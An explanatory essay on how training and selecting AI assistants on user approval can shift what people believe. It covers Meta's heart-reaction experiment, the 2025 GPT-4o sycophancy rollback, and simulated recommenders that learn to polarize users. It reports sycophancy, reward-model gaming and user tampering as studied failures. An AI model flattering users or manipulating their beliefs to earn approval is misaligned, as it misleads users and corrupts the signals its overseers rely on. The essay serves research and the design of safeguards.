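# User feedback to AI assistants as a pressure on what people believe

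## How an assistant can learn from its users, and why that might change their beliefs

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude release new versions several times a year. In shaping each version, they can draw on user feedback, among many other things. User feedback means any signal a developer records about how people responded to the previous version, such as whether they pressed the thumbs-up button, kept the conversation going, or came back the next day. Repeatedly adjusting an assistant towards whatever its users respond well to could, over time, shift what a large population believes, even if nobody intends it and no single conversation looks manipulative.

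OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives an acceptable answer to the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" One paragraph covers the public services the money could pay for and the argument from fairness, and the next covers discouraged investment and capital flight. The answer would be about as good with the paragraphs in the other order. Suppose an assistant shows each version to half of several million people, and that when people compare the two, 52 in 100 prefer the one that starts with the case for the tax. Training on those preferences makes that version more common in the next release, so more people read the case for the tax first. If the order even slightly affects what readers think afterward, opinion on the tax has moved a little, and some of the people whose opinion moved will rate the next version.

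The example is hypothetical, and it could happen only under several conditions. These are easier to understand once you know how a developer uses users' approval to shape an assistant's behaviour.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. Using an enormous collection of books, web pages and code, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at guessing what comes next. The resulting model can continue any document but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. The training that follows is called post-training, and one part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the roots of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

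Developers usually start by training the model to imitate good responses to a wide range of prompts, written by people or existing models. This teaches the model to answer at all. But good answers are slow to write, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write one.

So the developer builds a second model, the reward model, whose only job is to predict how highly a person would rate a response. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. Its developers, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), took a language model, removed its last layer and trained what remained to read a prompt and a response and put out a single number. The training data are comparisons: raters see several answers to the same prompt and indicate which they prefer. In the common form of the method, the gap between two scores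 *r* gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. The 52–48 split over the tax answer corresponds to a score gap of only 0.08. Because the score predicts approval, accuracy raises it only to the extent that raters notice and reward accuracy.

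Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights of those signals shape the model's behaviour. If answers that put revenue first score slightly better, the update makes them more likely, even if nobody at the company has thought about paragraph order.

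Pushed too far, this goes wrong in a well-known way. A reward model is an approximation, fitted to the kind of text its raters saw, and a long enough search will turn up strange answers that score highly and that people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, the quantity that training maximizes is

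$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, ρ the earlier model and π the one in training. If the new model gives a response exactly as often as the old one did, the logarithm is zero and the penalty vanishes. The more the new model favours a response compared with the old one, the more that response costs. The number β sets the price.

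The penalty slows change without ruling it out. At the optimum of this formula, the new odds between two answers equal the old odds multiplied by *e* raised to the score gap divided by β. If the two tax answers start at 50–50, with the gap still at 0.08 and β at 0.1, the revenue-first version rises to 69%. If the developer then repeats the process from the updated model, with the same rater preferences, it rises to 83%, and after a third round to 92%. With β at 0.5, the first round yields only 54%. These figures are not forecasts, because real training usually stops short of the optimum and mixes in other signals, but they illustrate how a 52–48 split in approval can become a wider split in answers. A penalty measured from the latest version limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves over many rounds.

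The 2019 paper already included a variant in which the developers kept collecting human judgements of the model's new outputs and periodically retrained the reward model on them. When the judges are members of the public who have been using the assistant for months, their later judgements may partly reflect what the assistant has told them.

Not all of post-training depends on approval, though. For mathematics and programming, a developer can reward answers that pass an automatic check, and Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains that this technique uses the same reinforcement-learning loop. A question about taxes has no answer key, so the score has to come from hired raters, users, or another model applying written rules.

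### A/B tests and engagement

User reactions can also shape an assistant without entering its training, because companies use them to decide which version to release. In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested making ad headlines longer. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on online experiments, recounts that nobody expected much of the idea and it went untested for more than six months. When a developer tried it on a random share of users, revenue rose by 12%.

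That was an A/B test, in which the company splits users at random into two groups, gives each group its own version, keeps each person on the same version from visit to visit, and compares what the groups do. Since chance decides who gets which version, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. The company also needs a measure to compare the groups by. Kohavi and his co-authors give the example of "active days per user", the number of days on which a person visited and did something. A usable measure has to change within a week or two, but the company cares about results over years, so the measure is always a stand-in for those results.

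Large services can detect very small differences this way. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, about 10,000 rated answers per version are enough to distinguish a 52% approval rate from a 50% one. Detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points takes about a million per version, which a popular assistant can collect.

A/B tests of an assistant often compare two whole models. OpenAI describes trying a candidate on a small number of users before release and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The two models would differ in thousands of ways, and the test can't isolate the effect of any one difference, such as the order of paragraphs in a tax answer. An A/B test therefore gives much less specific feedback than a reward model, which scores every answer separately. It matters more as a check before release. If training has already made the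 answers more pleasing, the new model will tend to pass a test that counts approval.

Many of the yardsticks measure engagement, such as clicks, messages sent, time spent and days active. The concept comes from recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed or a list of videos. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) defines engagement in terms of behavioural data that designers think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else, and warns that the data will not match any specific value perfectly. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) observes that a person may reply to a post out of anger. People may also watch addictive videos out of temptation. Engagement with an assistant is ambiguous in a slightly different way, because someone who sends five more messages about the wealth tax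 may be fascinated or may still be waiting for a straight answer.

### Belief, attitude, preference

"Changing people's opinions" can mean changing their beliefs, attitudes or preferences. Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) defines belief as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true", using "attitude" in the broad philosophical sense of any mental stance. Social psychologists use the word more narrowly, for a fairly lasting evaluation of a person, thing or idea as good or bad, and that is the useful sense in research on opinion. A preference is what someone would choose.

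A person's belief, attitude and preference about the same tax can change separately. A reader may learn from an assistant that the tax would bring in less than she thought, which changes a belief. She may still like the idea of the tax, so her attitude stays the same, but now choose a spending cut over it if a ballot offers both. People can at least partly check the belief about revenue against the facts, which they can't do in the same way with a preference, so a change in that belief could be an improvement.

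A user's rating depends on their preferences, beliefs and mood as well as on the quality of the answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) groups preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", meaning anything about a person that affects how they evaluate what an AI does. A developer who sees approval rise cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the answers got better, the users got happier, or the users changed their minds.

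### The four conditions

For user feedback to shift a population's beliefs in the way the tax example imagines, four things must hold:

1. Users' reactions reach the decisions that shape the assistant, either in training or in the choice of which version to release.
2. Those reactions depend partly on what users already believe or like to hear.
3. The updated assistant's answers therefore change in a consistent direction.
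4. The answers change what people believe, and the changed beliefs affect how people react later.

If any one of them fails, the chain fails. Each is an empirical matter, and different evidence bears on each.

User reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, might never affect an assistant's training, because a company can train on the judgements of hired raters and on written rules instead. However, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes both a reward model for users' "love" reactions and a live A/B test of the resulting assistants.

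Users' reactions might also have nothing to do with opinion. If people approve of answers because they are clear and correct, training on that approval makes answers clearer and more correct, and any resulting shift in beliefs is presumably towards the truth. The concern arises only if people also reward agreement. Even then, opposite tastes partly cancel. If 60 of 100 raters lean towards revenue-first and 40 lean the other way, and each group chooses its favoured version 55% of the time, the pooled preference is only 51–49. This cancellation matters because, as Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, today's language models mostly optimize for all users together, whereas a feed optimizes for each user separately. An assistant that adapted to each person would lose the cancellation, and might push people's beliefs further apart without changing the average.

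A model can change a great deal between versions without moving in a consistent direction. If one update favours revenue-first answers and the next reverses it, little change accumulates. Other reward signals and explicit rules about balance may also outweigh a weak preference among users. User feedback must push the model in the same direction from version to version for its effect to build up, though the push may be very small.

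The last condition requires that answers change what readers believe and that the changed beliefs affect how readers react to later answers. A reader who gets the same facts in a different order may not change her mind. If she does but rates answers as before, the population's beliefs shift once and nothing amplifies the shift. The process becomes a loop only if both things happen. Qiu and colleagues describe this loop as one in which models learn beliefs from people, reinforce them through the text they generate, and absorb them again. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing training methods treat human preferences as fixed, although preferences change and the AI system may be one of the causes. This assumption would hide the loop from developers, because a high rating looks the same whether the answer suited users' existing preferences or changed them.

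### How this differs from propaganda

A company or a government that wanted people to favour a wealth tax could instruct its assistant to argue for one, and an investigator might find the instruction. When the pressure comes from user feedback, nobody has chosen an opinion and there is no instruction to find. Both tax answers contain the same two sides, and every employee could sincerely follow the *Model Spec*, which forbids steering users in pursuit of an agenda and counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of steering.

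The two problems also call for different remedies. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from an online forum, makes a separate recommendation for each: prohibit manipulative uses of deployed products, and "avoid finetuning models to naive customer feedback". The prohibition would not cover the tax example, and neither would most definitions of manipulation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave, defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and a fair summary of two positions does not bypass it. But the document also treats scale as a separate concern, because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society".

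An assistant can lean politically even if no user has ever rated it, because the text it first trained on may lean one way, and so may the hired raters. A political lean is therefore not by itself a sign of either problem. Evidence for the feedback chain has to show that the lean grew or changed direction because of how users reacted.

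## Which user signals train and select assistants today

Developers can train an assistant on users' reactions or use those reactions to choose which version to release. Meta and OpenAI have each done both, and there are detailed accounts of how.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's assistant can press and hold a message to add a heart to it. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers tried to train the assistant to get more hearts.

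To decide which signal to use, the researchers first compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first visit. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation, even after the researchers controlled for how much a person had used the assistant on the first day. This may be only because people who enjoy chatbots both give hearts and come back. But if a company picks a rating because it correlates with return visits, training for that rating is partly an attempt to train for return visits.

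The researchers then built a reward model by training a small language model on a million responses from real conversations to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. They raised the share of hearted responses in the data to 10%, far above the natural rate. When they read through the data, they found that users tended to heart encouraging messages, cheerful goodbyes and factual answers they took to be correct. The reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and the researchers considered it useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since few people heart a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety score to compensate.

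Finally, they trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much hearts counted. All three used a weight of 0.7 for a helpfulness score and 0.3 for a safety score, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
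|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in one heart-trained version and 28% in the other. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in the two versions. The 9.7% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send dozens.

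Meta's training on heart reactions had the unintended effect of making its assistant say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often add one as they leave. The version with the most weight on hearts overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on the number of messages sent would presumably have had the opposite effect, so user feedback can change an assistant in different ways depending on which signal the company picks.

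Here, as in the tax example, a feature spread through an assistant's answers because people happened to reward it, but this time the users were real and the pressure was much stronger. A 52–48 preference makes one tax answer about 8% more popular than the other, while "bye" accompanied a doubling of hearts. The biggest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the changes the researchers describe are mostly changes of tone, which would be hard to mistake for a change of political slant.

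### Fifteen generations of AI characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement itself as the stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024.

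Meta tested each new version against the current one for a week, typically on 10% of traffic each. "Breadth" was the average share of measurement periods that week in which a user engaged at all. "Depth" was the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The definition doesn't specify whether "amount" means messages, minutes or something else. Seven of the eight post-launch versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Engagement with the product grew over the whole period, but Nie and colleagues caution that the model updates do not account for all of that growth.

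The main training signal came from trained annotators. They read conversations, many from real traffic, compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. The researchers preferred these judgements because data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They built models to predict five user signals: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart, written feedback, and whether the person continued the conversation within ten minutes. They ended up using only continuation and thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate replies. The best replies became examples for the next model to imitate.

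They judged these signals unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, for reasons that also bear on Meta's experiment with hearts:

- People tend to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over asking what the person meant.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and compliments are common, so the signal rewards flattery.
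- Romantic role-play and image requests attract very different rates of approval, and a reward model can score well by recognizing the topic without judging the reply.
- A user who was already pleased may approve of whatever comes next.

The annotators who provided the main signal were choosing what would engage users, and the questions put to them changed in response to feedback from the live product. Meta also used engagement to decide how to train the models. It switched to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm after an A/B test showed 1.5% more engagement breadth. In another test, training on prompts from the latest model's own conversations produced 10.6% more engagement depth than training on older ones. Users' behaviour can therefore shape every later version through the choice of training method, even when a company relies on hired raters for all its ratings.

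The twelfth version shows the limits of this kind of optimization, because training produced replies that scored well but that people did not especially want. The reward model preferred its replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%. This rule protects engagement, but it would not stop a change that misleads users if they like it.

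Some traits did change a lot over the 15 versions. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The developers were tracking both measures and wanted both changes, so these figures do not isolate the effect of users' reactions. In an experiment with emojis, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that including them could not raise a reply's score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on, which means a new model can pick up a habit from old conversations even if nobody rewards it.

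### Clicks as ratings

Meta has also used people's clicks to train the language model that suggests alternative ad wordings to Facebook advertisers who ask for them. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the model on past click-through rates, the share of views that lead to a click. They paired old ads that differed only in wording and treated the one with more clicks as the preferred answer, so thousands of people rated each ad without knowing it.

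A ten-week test in 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either this model or one trained to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with the click-trained model, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The evidence for a real gain is moderate (p = 0.03). Advertisers with the click-trained model also created 18.5% more ad variations, which suggests that they liked its suggestions.

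The study tested an ad tool rather than an assistant, and it covers one round of training on old data, with no feedback loop. Advertisers also chose which texts to run. The study is relevant because the click-trained text slightly changed what readers did, even though those readers had rated nothing. Clicks were a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to train on easily. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the same method could help rewrite messages for public-awareness campaigns, such as those on vaccination, where the purpose would be to change people's minds.

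### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that, by the company's own account, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

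The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI concluded that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

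The checks before release had mostly gone well. The usual automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe an earlier stage of selection in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In live tests of those finalists, users preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

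The dissent came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and set up an internal chat channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts say that OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and that it gave more weight to the figures from users than to the testers' impressions.

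Users began complaining at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. User feedback had helped cause the problem, but public complaints also helped expose it, because the people who made them reacted very differently from the average participant in the A/B test.

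It is hard to say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the system prompt may also have contributed. Goldman (2025) quotes a version, published by a user known as Pliny, that included the instruction "try to match the user’s vibe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which would include the March version the company went back to.

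If the extra thumbs reward was new in April, it cannot explain flattery in March, but other user signals might. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), attributes 4o's sycophancy to a broader shift towards training on user feedback. People involved in the training told the reporters that 4o had learned from head-to-head comparisons, in which ChatGPT, millions of times a day, showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. Early versions that relied heavily on this data improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did well with users. Engineers therefore kept using the method in later updates, though some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

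OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, OpenAI also said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

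These measures suit a model that flatters users openly, because a tester can notice flattery within a few messages. No tester would notice that a model puts the case for a wealth tax first in 52 answers out of 100. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help if users tire of flattery, but it may not help at all if they come to like what they have grown used to.

### Selection without training on users

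If OpenAI had left out the thumbs reward, HH might have been less sycophantic. But the company would still have tested several candidates on users and compared how they did, and choosing among finished models also applies optimization pressure.

Suppose a developer trains five candidate models using only hired raters and written rules. The models differ by accident in many ways, including how often they present the case for a wealth tax before the case against it. The developer releases the model that brings the most users back. If presenting the case for the tax first is correlated with more return visits, the released model will tend to do so more often than the average candidate, even though no user's reaction was used to train any of them.

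A standard approximation gives the size of the effect. If the traits vary in the familiar bell-curve pattern, then

$$\text{expected shift per release} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where σ is the typical spread of the trait among the candidates, ρ is the correlation between the trait and the test score, and *m*ₖ is the average lead of the best of *k* candidates, measured in standard deviations. For two candidates the lead is 0.56, and for five it is 1.16.

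Paragraph order on tax questions surely has almost no effect on whether people return. If ρ is 0.05, which may be too high, choosing the best of five models shifts the trait by about 0.06σ per release, or about 0.6σ after ten releases that each start from the last winner. Over the same releases, accidental differences between the chosen models would move the trait by around 3σ in one direction or the other. It would take roughly 300 releases for the effect of selection to match that of chance.

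Flattery is different, because users notice it. With ρ at 0.5, the shift is 0.58σ per release and nearly 6σ after ten releases, about twice the random movement. These values are invented, but the contrast does not depend much on the exact numbers. A/B tests can select quickly for something that strongly affects how people feel about an assistant, but only weakly for a slight slant on one political question. Such a slant would spread quickly this way only if it went along with something users notice, such as the assistant agreeing with them.

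A/B tests also look weak when measured by information. Picking one of five models conveys at most 2.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The million labelled responses in Meta's heart data could convey up to about 470,000 bits. On this view, A/B tests provide far too little information to teach a model anything detailed about how to win people over, and most of what an assistant does must come from its training.

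The objection is right about detail, but a single decision can accept or reject an update containing thousands of changes that some other process produced. HH's sycophancy, for example, came from training, and the A/B test helped the model reach release. Companies also make many more of these decisions than releases. Meta ran live tests on promising changes to its training methods as well as on finished models, and a winning method can stay in use for years. This selection could even favour models that change their users, if the changed users come back more often.

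A company can also make such choices without running a live test each time. Meta's researchers gave the same 10,000 prompts to ten models that had not been trained to earn hearts, and scored the answers with the heart reward model. The average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in A/B tests. The researchers proposed using the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Screening candidates would then cost very little, but with diminishing gains. Choosing the best of a thousand shifts a trait less than three times as far as choosing the best of five. The prediction may also become less reliable once developers train models to raise the score, as happened with the twelfth character model and a different reward model.

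### Practice since the rollback

OpenAI continued to use user signals. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. It also came with a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. According to *Introducing GPT‑5*, OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. Users' reactions therefore help determine which model answers each message, as well as which models OpenAI releases.

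Commercial pressure remained strong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them. People do return to tools that work, and a drop in return visits is a good sign that an update has broken something. But HH shows that people also return to an assistant that flatters them, and a count of return visits can't distinguish between these reasons.

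In December 2025 Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues write that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and wanted the benefits, since such training had substantially raised daily use. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day by then, but that could be about 100,000 people, some of them deeply attached to it. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that by October 2026 OpenAI was increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should contradict users when they are wrong. A company can pursue that goal while also training on user signals, and the result depends on how much weight it gives each.

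OpenAI's two accounts of the April update do not give the share of the reward that came from thumbs ratings, or the margin by which the update won its A/B test. Altman's memo indicates what he wanted, which is weaker evidence of how OpenAI trained its later models than a description of the training would be. Meta published its weights for the heart experiment, but the character study gives only the general recipe. These two companies' practices also cannot be assumed to match those of Anthropic, Google or xAI, whose assistants compete for many of the same users but may learn from them quite differently.

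## The incentive to change users, and drift without one

User feedback could change what people believe or prefer through two mechanisms. One is an influence incentive, where a system scores higher if it changes its users, so training or selection favours versions that change them. The other is drift, where many small updates add up to a change in users even though nothing rewards that change. The results can look alike from outside, but the remedies differ, and a developer who has removed the incentive may still have the drift.

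### One user, two topics

Suppose a recommender shows a user one of two topics at each of 20 steps, and its reward at each step is the probability of a click. For topic A, that probability is always 0.6. For topic B, it starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 with each showing, up to 0.9, because each showing makes the user like the topic more.

Showing A every time earns 12 clicks in total, and showing B every time earns 17. A learner trained to maximize the total therefore shows B and changes the user's taste, although it is rewarded only for clicks. A one-step learner, trained to maximize only the next click, shows A because the chance of a click is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B.

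This can happen even over a short horizon. B's running total equals A's at the third step and exceeds it at the fourth. Even a learner that valued each later click at only 55% of the one before it would do better with B. This comparison doesn't show whether acquiring the taste leaves the user worse off.

The same numbers can also produce drift. Recommenders often show a few items at random to gather data. After two random showings of B, the next would earn 0.7, more than A. A one-step learner with up-to-date estimates therefore switches to B and keeps showing it until the user's taste for B reaches its maximum. The user ends up with the same new taste, but the learner was only following the user's current taste at each step.

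### Selection can restore the incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that one-step training can fail to solve the problem of influence incentives. The paper calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the score, and "hidden" if the learner nevertheless acts as if it were absent. One-step training hides an influence incentive without removing it, and a change elsewhere in the training process can lead the learner to act on it.

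In a small game designed to test this, a learner either cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting gains it half a point more now but loses it one point at the next step, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating represents giving up reward now to improve the learner's future situation, which a one-step learner is not supposed to do. Ordinary one-step learners almost always defected, as intended.

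The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large populations now often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still trained only on the immediate reward. More frequent replacement made cooperation more likely.

Cooperation spread even when selection took place after every step, so that the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier and is receiving the benefit. Cooperators therefore score well on average, and copying high scorers spreads cooperation.

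An A/B test is also an outer loop. Suppose each step in the topic example is a day. A company compares a version that happens to favour A with one that favours B, and keeps each person on one version throughout. After two days the version favouring A leads by 1.2 to 1.1, but after a week the one favouring B leads by 5.3 to 4.2, so the company releases it. The week-long test rewarded a change in taste, even though neither version's training did.

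As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed "context swapping", which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that the benefit of each learner's investment goes to another learner. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly the original level in most settings. A company could do something similar by swapping its two groups of users every day. In the topic example, that would cut B's weekly total from 5.3 to 4.4 if tastes persist between showings. B would still win, because only a version that shows B can benefit from a taste for it.

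Context swapping also worked poorly in the researchers' larger experiment, a simulated news service in which a small neural network chose which type of article to put at the top. The simulation assumed that users grew more interested in the types they saw, and that those who liked the top article used the service more. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed sooner and by more, and a single type of user typically dominated the audience after a few hundred steps.

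Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate. Among less accurate ones, it was associated with smaller shifts. A weak system could therefore pass a test for this problem that a stronger one trained in the same way could fail. The simulation shows that selection can amplify the effect of articles on people's interests, but it assumes this effect and so is not evidence that it exists.

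### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a learner with a long horizon from the start. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences.

Their simulated recommender gave each user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10% chance of clicking on an item from either of the other sources. The researchers assumed that material from the opposing side strengthens people's attachment to their own, as some studies of social media have reported. They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the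 total future reward of each action.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing items, which lost about 0.3 expected clicks each. For the second half, it returned to left-wing items, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and matched the taste of centrists, whom its recommendations could not polarize. The strategy also carried over to simulated users who had not appeared in training.

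A crude alternative, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy even though a much less harmful one was nearly as good. A developer could therefore have ruled out the polarizing strategy with little loss of reward. As the researchers acknowledge, their model is far simpler than a real feed, and they did not test the deep-learning version of the algorithm that large platforms use.

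Some real recommenders now have longer horizons. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing service, that credits a recommendation with saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session. The team chose such signals because they predict whether people come back. Engagement and retention rose in A/B tests, and Pinterest uses the method in its home feed, search and notifications. The study doesn't test whether users' tastes change, but if a recommendation created a taste that led to more saves a few minutes later, the system would credit the recommendation with those saves.

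### Taking the incentive away

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a method for developers who want the benefits of a long horizon without the incentive to influence users. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to harm by acting on it deliberately. A path-specific objective gives the learner credit only for effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

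To do this, training scores each action as though the user's preferences had followed a baseline. The baseline can be what would have happened under a trusted default policy, an assumed natural rate of change, or no change from the present. With the no-change baseline, each showing of B in the topic example scores 0.5. Showing B twenty times then scores 10, against 12 for A, so the learner shows A. The learner gains nothing by changing the user's preferences, but if a friend later gets the user interested in B, it can observe the new taste and start showing B.

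Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in the simulated news service. It slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still changed, and even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions, but they point out that stability is hard to prove.

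Applying the method to an assistant would be difficult for other reasons too. The developer would need a causal model of how answers affect beliefs and a way to observe those beliefs. Experiments generally cannot identify these path-specific effects over more than one step, so the developer would have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. To score an answer about a wealth tax, for example, the developer would have to estimate how the user would have rated it without the influence of the assistant's earlier answers.

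A frozen model of preferences also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently, while the recommender keeps using their old preferences. Somebody also has to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which is a moral choice.

### How a small preference compounds

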